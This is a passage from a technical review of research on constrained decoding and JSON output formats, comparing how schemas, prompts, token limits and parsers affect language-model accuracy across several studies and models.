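Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier samples to identify which openings tend to lead to invalid outputs, and gradually corrects the probabilities. They tested it with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. The probabilities usually moved closer to the target, but ASAp solved almost the same problems as ordinary blocking. Correct samples were 38% more common with ASAp than with blocking on one set of programming problems and 73% less common on another. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples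 and blocking produced 12, while on another ASAp produced 69 and blocking produced 363.

Slow convergence explains part of this mixed result. In addition, following the model's own probabilities more closely helps only when the model favours the right answer. If "partly false" were the correct verdict on exercise, ordinary blocking would be right 55% of the time and whole-answer rescaling only 10%.

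Newer corrections are much faster. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate c from the parser and lexer states that the decoding software already tracks. With the best versions of this program, the distance from the target distribution averaged between a fifth and a quarter of what it was with ordinary blocking. They took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

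### The projection tax

Reddy and colleagues measure how far constrained decoding moves a model from its free-text probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At a single step it equals log(1/Z), which is 0 when the software blocks nothing and grows as Z shrinks. They call the total over a whole output, averaged over the outputs that constrained decoding produces, the projection tax:

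projection tax = average of [log(1/Z₁) + log(1/Z₂) + … + log(1/Zₙ)]

In the exercise example, Z is 1 at the first word. After "partly" it is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11. The model reaches that point 55% of the time, so the tax is 0.55 × log 11, or about 1.32 with natural logarithms. With whole-answer rescaling, the tax would be log 2, or about 0.69, the lowest possible for any method that produces only valid answers. The other 0.63 comes from blocking one step at a time.

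A high tax doesn't necessarily mean the record is wrong. If a model would normally answer in prose, it may give an opening bracket a probability of only 0.01. Forcing the bracket adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the tax. But every valid record starts with that bracket, so forcing it multiplies each record's probability by the same factor and doesn't favour one verdict over another.

Reddy and colleagues argue that such forced tokens do harm in a different way, by making the model continue from text it would rarely have written, which can change its probabilities when it reaches the answer. In their example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an "answer" field. Constrained decoding gives 27, but the correct answer is 14. Z is near zero for the first few tokens and below 0.53 throughout.

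The example doesn't clearly show that the brackets caused the mistake. The number 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, and the record had no field for working. The model may have needed to write out the last two steps. Reddy and colleagues' remedy, drafting an answer in prose before constraining it, both lets the model write out those steps and makes the brackets more likely, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

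Forcing a model to use a format that the prompt never mentions seems harmful. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left this combination out of its experiments because it produced incoherent output. If the prompt asks for JSON, the opening bracket becomes a likely token, and much of the harm should disappear.

### A proof that constraints can't lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that blocking can't reduce a model's expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer. Let P(Y*) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y* without constraints, and let Z₁ to Zₙ be the permitted probabilities at each step on the way to that answer. With constraints, the probability becomes

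P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

No Z can be larger than 1, so the result is at least P(Y*). It is larger if the software blocks a token with positive probability at any step in generating the correct answer.

The exercise example is consistent with the proof, although the constraint seems to do harm there. The model writes the correct verdict, "true", in one step, and the software blocks nothing at that step. The probability of "true" is therefore 0.45 / 1, the same as in free text. The constraint moves all the probability of "partly true" to "partly false", which is also wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. This could still be a worse result for the health agency, because "partly true" is closer to the truth.

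The constraint could double accuracy if only the first word of the model's most likely wrong verdict were different. Suppose that verdict were "mostly true" instead of "partly true", again with a probability of 0.50. No permitted verdict starts with "mostly", so the software would block it at the first step. Z would be 0.50 and the probability of "true" would rise to 0.90.

The proof is about sampling, but a similar argument covers greedy decoding. If greedy decoding without constraints produces the correct answer, each token of that answer is the most likely one at its step. Removing other tokens doesn't change that, so greedy decoding with constraints produces the same answer.

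### When the proof does not apply

A schema can exclude the correct answer. Suppose a leaflet promotes a new supplement that nobody has tested properly, and the model would write "unclear" 70% of the time. If the schema allows only "true" and "false", accuracy falls from 70% to zero. The agency would get a definite verdict on every such leaflet, with no sign that the model would usually have answered "unclear".

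Accuracy can also fall when several answers count as correct but the schema permits only some of them. In the exercise example, a lenient checker might accept both "true" and "partly true". The model would then be right 95% of the time in free text and 45% with the constraint. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a common case in which a model puts valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, which uses a pair of markers to display text as code. Many programs accept such an answer, but a strict schema blocks it. If a developer counts it as correct, the proof applies only if the schema permits it too.

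The proof compares the model with and without blocking after the same reasoning, and a developer can easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose a model would reach the right verdict on a difficult leaflet 90% of the time after a page of reasoning, but only 60% of the time after one sentence. A schema with a short limit on the reason field forces the shorter reasoning. Blocking invalid verdicts might then raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, as the proof allows, but accuracy would still be 25 points lower than with free text. The proof doesn't cover this loss, or any effect of the instructions that Anthropic adds to the prompt for structured outputs.

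### Constraints on format, answers and reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three types, and one schema for the leaflet can contain all of them:

| Type | Example in a claim-and-verdict schema | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The record has a claim and a verdict, each with any text | Missing brackets, wrong keys, prose before the record |
| Validity | The verdict is "true", "false" or "unclear" | "mostly false", "no", an empty verdict |
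| Reasoning | A reason field before the verdict starts with "The evidence shows" | Reasons that start in any other way |

A format constraint has little direct effect on what the claim says, because nearly all text is valid inside the claim's quotation marks and Z stays close to 1. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) points out that the grammar also doesn't require the claim to end, so a model can keep writing valid text until it hits the length limit. Format constraints mainly fix structural errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, they raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 79–93% to 100% for all five models. They were not expected to fix instruction-following errors, such as leaving out a function call the user had asked for.

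Validity constraints can also correct the content, because they use what the developer knows about the possible answers. For a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, Nguyen and colleagues' schema permits only those numbers. However, the developer has to be right about the possible answers, and the permitted wording should suit the model. When Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points.

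A validity constraint on the claim field is riskier than one on the verdict. An agency might permit only ten standard claims to make them easy to count. If a leaflet made a claim that wasn't on the list, it would be misreported as one of the ten. A strict length limit could cut off the end of a claim, including a qualification such as "in some patients".

Constraining a model's reasoning isn't guaranteed to improve its verdict, because the constraint changes the text on which the model bases that verdict. In practice, constraints exclude some good reasoning and some bad, so theory alone can't predict whether a given constraint will help. For example, requiring the reasoning to open with "The evidence shows" might lead a model to recall the trials of copper bracelets, but for the untested supplement it might lead the model to describe evidence that doesn't exist.

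## Did the 2024 finding that JSON harms reasoning survive re-testing?

The best-known evidence that JSON harms reasoning is *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that format restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability and that stricter restrictions generally did more harm. When other researchers repeated the tests with better prompts, most of the loss disappeared, but it persisted in some small models and on one task, tracking swapped objects.

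### The original experiments

Tam and colleagues tested five models on the same three kinds of reasoning task that Singh used to compare field orders: school maths, joining last letters and tracking swapped objects. They compared a format request, JSON mode and two-pass generation against free-form text. Two-pass generation scored close to free-form text. The JSON records had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Each score is an average over nine prompts, combining three task descriptions with three wordings of the format.

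The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks. Tam and colleagues list JSON-mode scores for only three of these models.

| Model | Maths, text | Maths, JSON request | Maths, JSON mode | Letters, text | Letters, JSON request | Letters, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
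| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – | 57.7 | 56.7 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – | 56.8 | 39.0 | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell with each step towards a stricter format, but the other models showed no such clear pattern. Gemini and Gemma lost little or no accuracy on school maths when asked for JSON, and Llama did better there in JSON mode than when the prompt asked for JSON. On the swapped-objects task, four of the five models scored higher when asked for JSON than in text, though two of them gained only about a point or less. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25.2% on the last-letters task has a standard deviation of 29 points across the nine prompts.

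Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point drop on school maths was probably mostly a failure to write valid JSON, since 60% of its JSON answers produced parsing errors. If those answers were counted as wrong, and would otherwise have been right as often as Claude's text answers, they account for about 52 of the 63 points. Claude scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors weren't the main cause of the losses overall. They weren't the main cause for Llama on the last-letters task, where accuracy fell by 42 points although only 0.15% of the JSON answers couldn't be parsed.

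JSON often didn't reduce accuracy on classification tasks. When choosing among 49 diseases for each patient, Gemini was right 41.6% of the time in text, 60.3% with a JSON request and 84.9% in JSON mode. Across all five models and four classification tasks, a JSON request produced higher scores than text in 13 of 20 comparisons. The largest drop with a JSON request was Llama's, from 65.3% to 39.5% on a task about types of stereotype, but it scored 74.6% in JSON mode.

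Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers. A verdict of "true", "false" or "unclear" is also a choice from a short list, so the classification results are probably a better guide than the maths scores for claims that are easy to judge.

### An answer before its reasoning

The JSON-mode scores on the last-letter task seem too low to be caused by the format alone. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "answer" key before the "reason" key in every JSON-mode response to this task. It scored 1.8%, about as low as GPT-4o-mini's score in Singh's answer-first test on the same kind of puzzle.

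Tam and colleagues give this count only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they say more generally that JSON mode failed to keep the reasoning first on reasoning tasks. Gemini's results suggest the same fault. It scored 77.0% on the last-letters task when the prompt asked for JSON, but 0.7% in JSON mode. Gemini sorted fields alphabetically at the time, which would explain the drop.

Part of the gap between text and JSON mode therefore came from whether the model reasoned first or answered first. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's then-new schema enforcement, which follows the declared field order. The model scored higher than in JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks, and on last letters it scored 86.1%, against 83.1% in text. Since an enforced schema is stricter than JSON mode, strictness alone can't explain the earlier losses.

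### The rebuttal from .txt

A detailed challenge soon came from .txt, which develops structured-generation software and so has a commercial interest in the question. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argued that the experiments had compared different prompts as well as different formats. For example, the text prompt for the last-letters task specified the answer format, while the JSON-mode prompt recorded for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe the tool or mention JSON or any fields.

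Kurt also objected to using a second model as a parser. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku read each answer and extract the final result, and called this a "perfect text parser". Kurt scored Llama's stored text answers to one last-letter prompt with three parsers. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern had missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", which are correct apart from the punctuation.

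The choice of parser could thus change the score for the same answers by 26 points. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, so the 61% doesn't show that they would beat Claude on new answers. Lenient parsing is reasonable if the aim is to measure reasoning. But a developer whose program needs exactly four letters could use far fewer of the text answers than the published scores suggest.

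Kurt reran the last-letter task with Llama. The original worked example had two names while every question had four, so Kurt replaced it with one that had four. With the same text prompt in both conditions, accuracy was 66% without constrained decoding and 68% with it. With a JSON prompt that described both fields and included an example, accuracy was 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. Constrained decoding also gave small gains on the school maths and swapped objects tasks.

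### A replication that found a loss

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepted much of the rebuttal but doubted that results from one model would hold for others. Castillo first repeated the Llama tests with a change to Kurt's unconstrained prompt for school maths and last letters, which seemed unfair because it also showed JSON examples and asked for JSON. Castillo's unconstrained prompt instead let the model reason in ordinary text and then write "ANSWER:" and the result. Every prompt included three worked examples.

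| Task, Llama 3 8B | Kurt, unconstrained | Kurt, constrained | Castillo, unconstrained | Castillo, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Last letters | 73.3% | 77.3% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Swapped objects | 40.7% | 44.4% | 42.7% | 43.9% |

The four-point gain on the last-letters task amounts to six of 150 questions, so these results are better evidence against a large loss than for a real improvement.

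Kurt mostly measured the effect of constrained decoding on a model that had already been asked for JSON, which leaves out any harm from the request itself. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether the request or constrained decoding does more harm. Lee and colleagues found losses in open-weight models with or without constrained decoding, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to constrained decoding.

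Castillo then ran the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Test | Text | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Tam and colleagues | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| School maths | Castillo, no examples | 94.3% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| School maths | Castillo, three examples | 93.9% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | Tam and colleagues | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| Last letters | Castillo, no examples | 87.3% | 90.0% | 87.3% |
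| Last letters | Castillo, three examples | 92.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Swapped objects | Tam and colleagues | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Swapped objects | Castillo, no examples | 95.1% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Swapped objects | Castillo, three examples | 92.7% | 62.6% | 65.9% |

The new prompts removed nearly all of the loss on the school maths and last-letter tasks, but revealed a larger loss on the swapped-objects task. Tam and colleagues had found a gap of only one point there between text and an enforced schema. A better text prompt raised the text score to 95.1% and widened the gap to five points, and with three examples the gap grew to 27 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 246 questions, and chance is very unlikely to produce a 27-point gap on a set of that size.

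The worked examples lowered the enforced-schema score by 24 points and the text score by only about two. Perhaps the JSON examples led the model to reason more briefly, but Castillo doesn't report answer lengths. Further prompt changes didn't close the gap.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) later found a similar problem in GPT-4o-mini. JSON lowered its accuracy by 24 points on 100 swapped-object problems, but lowered GPT-4o's by only one point. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo), a broader study of 11 models, reports that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have no training in following instructions, but frequently harmed instruction-tuned models on generation tasks.

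### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

The most cited finding against a general loss in reasoning comes from researchers at American Express. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight tasks, comparing plain text with JSON, XML and YAML. All the formats had the same two parts, reasoning and then an answer, and the prompts described them in the same words. The main experiments only requested each format in the prompt, so they did not test constrained decoding.

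The researchers also varied the instructions by telling the model to approach each problem as a suitable expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. They could then classify each result as apparently caused by the format alone, the instructions alone, both or neither. When both mattered, they also tested whether the two were statistically linked among equally correct answers. The analysis is causal in that the researchers set both factors themselves instead of observing them.

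For each of the five roles, they used McNemar's test to compare a structured format with text on the same questions. They then combined the five results with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a z-score and adds the scores up. Because the same questions appear under every role, the z-scores are correlated, and the sum has to allow for that. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the combined score is

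Z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅) / √(5 + 20ρ)

Yuan and colleagues set ρ at 0.3. They also counted every comparison twice, at significance levels of 0.05 and 0.1, so the 48 scenarios are really 24 comparisons: eight tasks in three formats. The five exceptions come from only three of these:

| Task and format | Text | Structured | p-value | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.030 | 2 |
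| Last letters, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 0.039 | 2 |
| Whether code compiles, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 0.051 | 1 |

One of the three is an improvement. If format never mattered, chance would put two or three of the 24 p-values below 0.1, so these exceptions would be weak evidence by themselves. The swapped-objects p-value also depends on the assumed correlation, rising to 0.063 if ρ is 0.5.

Tests with GPT-4.1 make it much more likely that JSON really does reduce accuracy on the swapped-objects task. The model's accuracy fell from 98.5% in text to 85.9% in JSON (p < 0.001). The reasoning model o3 showed no significant effect on any of its three tasks, and it answered every swapped-objects question correctly in JSON.

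The 43 scenarios without a significant effect aren't equally informative. GPT-4o scored 25% in text and 33% in JSON on a set of questions about running computer networks, but with only 40 items, that gap could be due to chance. A task with 1,782 items provides much better evidence. The model had to say whether a statement matched a loan applicant's record, which resembles filling in a verdict field when the evidence is in the prompt. Its accuracy was 69.3% in text and 70.0% in JSON.

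Small models were more sensitive to the output format. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1% in text but 60.3% in JSON, even though Yuan and colleagues excluded questions where its JSON was invalid. This seems to conflict with Kurt's results for the older Llama 3 8B. But Kurt showed the model JSON examples, while Yuan and colleagues gave Llama none for JSON and averaged over five roles, including the chef and the artist. Either of these differences, or the change of model, could explain the conflict.

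### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Tam and colleagues showed that asking for JSON can sharply reduce accuracy in ordinary use, but they did not show that the JSON syntax was responsible. Kurt showed that constrained decoding need not harm a small model's performance when it has a good JSON prompt. Castillo's results rule out the claim that structured output is always as good as text. Yuan and colleagues' results make it unlikely that format requests generally reduce GPT-4o's performance.

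Researchers can isolate the effect of the format only if the prompts match in wording and level of detail. Fan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 competition maths problems with either a one-line request to think step by step or a long JSON template that asked for several kinds of analysis. Accuracy was 88.7% with the one-line request and 52.5% with the template. It was 80.7% with a third prompt, which asked for the same analysis in prose, so eight points of the 36-point drop seem to come from the extra instructions.

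The worked examples in both conditions should use the same solved problems, with reasoning of the same length, and should match the questions. Both conditions are also worth running without examples, because the gap Castillo found on swapped objects was five times as large with examples as without.

The keys also have to be in the same order in every condition, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses showed that the prompt alone can't guarantee this.

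The way answers are parsed can change scores more than the format does. When Tam and colleagues scored text answers to school maths with a strict pattern instead of a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 25.8%. Scores also depend on how invalid JSON is counted. Yuan and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini, another small model they tested, lost three points on school maths when they excluded questions with invalid output and 17 when they counted invalid output as wrong. Reporting both figures would separate reasoning errors from formatting errors.

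Errors in the answer key can also favour one format. Yuan and colleagues corrected the answers to five of the 150 last-letter questions, where the key had treated a double name such as "Juan Pablo" as one word. The correct answers have five letters, but Kurt's JSON schema permitted only four. An unconstrained model could therefore lose points for a correct answer, while the schema prevented a constrained model from giving it. The five questions are worth 3.3 points, nearly as much as the four-point gain from constrained decoding on this task.

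Finally, the token limit must be high enough for the model to finish its answer. JSON uses extra tokens, and in Fan's test, 49% of Claude Haiku 4.5's JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, within five points of the text score. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and a higher one hardly changed its score, so length doesn't explain every loss. Hidden reasoning can also be cut short. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces an implausible early score of 27.2% for a Qwen model to this problem.

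## Where does the loss come from, and which models still show it?

JSON can lower a model's accuracy in two ways. The instructions that ask for it may change how the model works through a problem, and constrained decoding may block words the model would have used. Separating these effects requires measuring accuracy on free-form answers, on answers to a format request, and on answers to the same request under constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues made all three measurements in April 2026. In open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy more than constrained decoding did, while three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for JSON.

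### The request and the decoder

The tests covered ten models and three reasoning tasks: graduate-level science questions, competition maths and logic puzzles. The models answered in free-form text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The short JSON schema had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The models ran without hidden reasoning and could write up to 8,192 tokens.

Of the 72 combinations of six open-weight models, three tasks and four formats, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, requesting the format was enough to produce the effect. Constrained decoding contributed in 15 and was the only cause in three. The average loss was 3.9 percentage points from the request and another 1.6 from constrained decoding.

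Judging by the averages, the decoder accounts for nearly 30% of the total loss. The averages are a better guide to its share than the counts of 36 and three, which could miss many small decoder effects because a loss of one or two points rarely reaches significance on a few hundred questions.

Its share was larger for maths in JSON. This table shows how many points each model gained or lost by answering in JSON instead of free-form text. The last two columns are averages across the three tasks.

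| Model | Maths, JSON requested | Maths, JSON enforced | All tasks, JSON requested | All tasks, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9.1 | −15.6 | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −4.7 | −3.9 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −11.9 | −22.8 | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
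| GPT-5 nano | −1.5 | +0.7 | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −0.5 | +2.2 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 | +4.7 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The first six models are open-weight. On maths, enforcing JSON nearly doubled the loss for Qwen3 32B and SmolLM3 3B. Across all six, the average maths loss rose from 6.6 points to about 11, so the decoder's effect matters to a developer who runs a small open model.

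A more detailed prompt didn't remove the loss. For maths in JSON without constraints, the six models lost 4.8 points on average when the prompt contained two worked examples, 6.8 when it contained the schema, and 8.3 when it contained both.

### Right answers in broken JSON

Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was invalid. Constrained decoding raised the share of the open models' JSON answers that were valid from 65.0% to 96.2%, but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 54.3%. Accuracy in free-form text was 61.5%.

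This scoring is right for measuring reasoning, but a health agency's software can't store a record it can't read. If valid and invalid answers were equally likely to be correct, the software would receive a correct, readable answer about 37% of the time without constraints and 52% with them. The constraint would be a large practical improvement, even though it slightly lowers reasoning accuracy.

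Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer that didn't fit the expected format as wrong. They used eleven open models, ten to solve problems and one to convert answers to another format. The tasks included school maths and joining the last letters of four or eight names. With the same prompt, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in every comparison they report, as long as the schema also restricted the possible answers, for example to exactly four letters.

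They also measured a constraint that enforced the JSON structure but allowed any text as the answer. These are the scores for joining four letters, with a reason field before the answer:

| Model | JSON requested | Structure enforced | Structure and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
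| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

Enforcing the structure made no difference to Qwen3 8B or Qwen3.5 4B. Qwen3.5 9B gained a lot because the scoring program could now read its answers, not because it reasoned better. Similarly, Gemma 2 scored 86.7% on school maths with constraints but 0% without them, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained answers were readable. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports the same pattern on a test of generating JSON to fit a schema. Every model did better when the software enforced JSON, and better still when it enforced the schema.

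Llama's 2.0% shows how much the prompt can matter. In Kurt's constrained JSON test, described earlier, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the same kind of puzzle with a prompt that included a worked example. Nguyen and colleagues gave no worked example in this test.

The scoring rules explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies, but not why constrained decoding lowered the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' models at all. The results don't fit the explanation that unconstrained models sometimes ignore the requested format, reason in ordinary prose and still get credit, which constrained models can't do. If that were the cause, the models that ignored the format most often should have lost the most under constraints. Without constraints, Nemotron wrote valid output only 40% of the time, yet its average accuracy across all formats was slightly higher with them. Qwen3 32B wrote valid output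 76% of the time and lost another 2.2 points under constraints.

The sampling settings may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding for the letter puzzles, so blocking can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the schema permits the correct answer. Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where blocking at an early token can change the model's line of reasoning.

### Closed models that lost little

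GPT-5 nano lost 5.9 points on average when asked for JSON, but GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained a little. GPT-5.4 nano's gain came almost entirely from logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 200 pairs of answers, half from GPT-5.4 nano and half from Grok, in which only the structured answer was correct. Most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors, so the gains weren't an artefact of scoring. The template may have led the models to work through the puzzles' rules more carefully.

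GPT-5.4 nano was far less reliable in other formats. Its maths accuracy fell by less than three points when the prompt asked for XML, but by 59 points when the software enforced it. Under enforcement, the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's structured-output training focused on JSON.

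### Long templates and hard problems

Fan argues that newer closed models seem immune only because researchers test them on problems that are too easy. Fan's main test used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths set. The JSON template was much longer than Lee and colleagues' schema and required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list the known values, name likely mistakes, check each step and describe another method before answering.

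Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with a one-line request to think step by step, 89.0% when asked for the full analysis in prose, and 88.7% with the JSON template. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% on the same prompts. The extra analysis therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about nine points, and writing it as JSON lowered it by another 19. Claude Haiku 4.5's 36-point drop, described earlier, was largely due to answers that hit the token limit. On school maths, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than four points.

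Fan then varied the length of the template. The shortest version with room for reasoning had two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The medium version split the reasoning into an approach and a list of steps. These scores come from separate runs, so the free-form figures differ slightly from those above:

| Model | Free-form | Two fields | Approach and steps | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
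| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

None of the four models lost a full point with two fields, even on these hard problems. A record with a claim, a short reason and a verdict is much closer to the two-field version than to the long template.

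Sonnet's result with the long template is less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan reran that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's serving software, but that is a guess. If the later scores are typical, long templates lower Sonnet's scores too.

Fan also compared the ways in which a developer can get structured output from GPT-4o-mini:

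| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long template, requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

JSON mode did better than the long template, even though JSON mode enforces valid syntax and the template, which is only a prompt, enforces nothing. Strictness therefore can't explain the order of these results. The nine-point gap between free-form text and JSON mode could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

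The forced tool call was so inaccurate because the model wrote only the arguments, without reasoning first. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to use the tool, it used it on just eight of 100 problems and scored 57%. A developer who collects verdicts through a forced tool call may have the same problem if there is no reason field and no hidden reasoning.

The evidence for a loss in a stronger model is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free-form text and 91.0% in JSON on 133 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and dropped four percentage points on 198 graduate-level science questions. Neither drop is statistically significant. Fan combined the two tests after seeing the results and got a p-value of 0.024, but adding a third, much harder test raised it to 0.17. On that test, Opus got 41 questions right only in free-form text and 40 right only in JSON.

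### Why the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 conflict

When asked for JSON, Haiku gained 1.1 points on maths in Lee and colleagues' test but lost 36 points in Fan's. The studies differed in schema length, token limit and problem difficulty.

In Fan's other results, Haiku did slightly better in JSON with the two-field schema than in free-form text on the same hard problems, so difficulty alone doesn't cause the loss. With the long template, a higher token limit recovered most of the loss. On school maths, Haiku scored 96% both in free-form text and with the long template. The 36-point loss therefore required a long template, a low token limit and problems that need long solutions.

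Haiku was especially likely to hit the limit because it writes unusually long solutions. On 77 problems that both Claude models solved in free-form text, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet used 94. With the long template, about half of Haiku's answers hit the limit, compared with 5% of Sonnet's.

A low token limit can cause a collapse like this without any JSON. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B solved 93.2% of a set of school maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 51.6% with a limit of 256.

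### Models with three billion parameters or fewer

Very small models, which can run on a phone or laptop, can also lose a lot of accuracy under constrained decoding. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on short, computer-generated problems. When asked for JSON, the models produced valid output 61.5% of the time and correct answers 19.7% of the time. Constrained decoding raised validity to 100% but lowered accuracy to 11.0%.

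Much of this loss may come from the lack of a reason field. The schema permitted only an answer, so a constrained model had nowhere to write its reasoning, while an unconstrained model could write some outside the JSON. On two-step arithmetic, only a third of the unconstrained answers were valid, and accuracy fell from 32.2% without the constraint to 5.3% with it. In a smaller test of four models, adding a reason field to the enforced schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, compared with 31.5% for a plain request.

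Ray also counted answers that were both correct and usable. Asking for JSON produced 12.0% and enforcing it 11.0%, so a developer who needs valid JSON would have lost little by enforcing it. The constraint lowered accuracy by 20 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B but raised it for SmolLM2 1.7B, which wrote poor JSON without the constraint. In a separate test, accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

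In a calendar test, Qwen2.5 1.5B read 200 meeting requests and filled in the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All its records were valid in both conditions, but 91.5% were correct when the model was asked for the format and only 48.0% with constrained decoding. All 104 incorrect records under the constraint had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. One listed a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

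Blocking invalid tokens can't easily explain this. The schema permitted the correct durations, and the model usually wrote them without the constraint. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, it should have written the same correct records under the constraint. Something else probably differed, such as the prompt's wording, random sampling, or a grammar stricter than the schema about spacing or field order. The prompt that Ray prints never names the required fields, yet every unconstrained record contained them, so at least one condition must have included further instructions.

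### Does the request shorten the reasoning?

Lee and colleagues favour the explanation that a format request makes models write less of their working. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured answer was shorter in 71%, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers that were correct in free-form text most often became wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer, with more than 40% becoming wrong in those groups. The pattern was nearly the same with and without constrained decoding, which suggests that the request is the cause.

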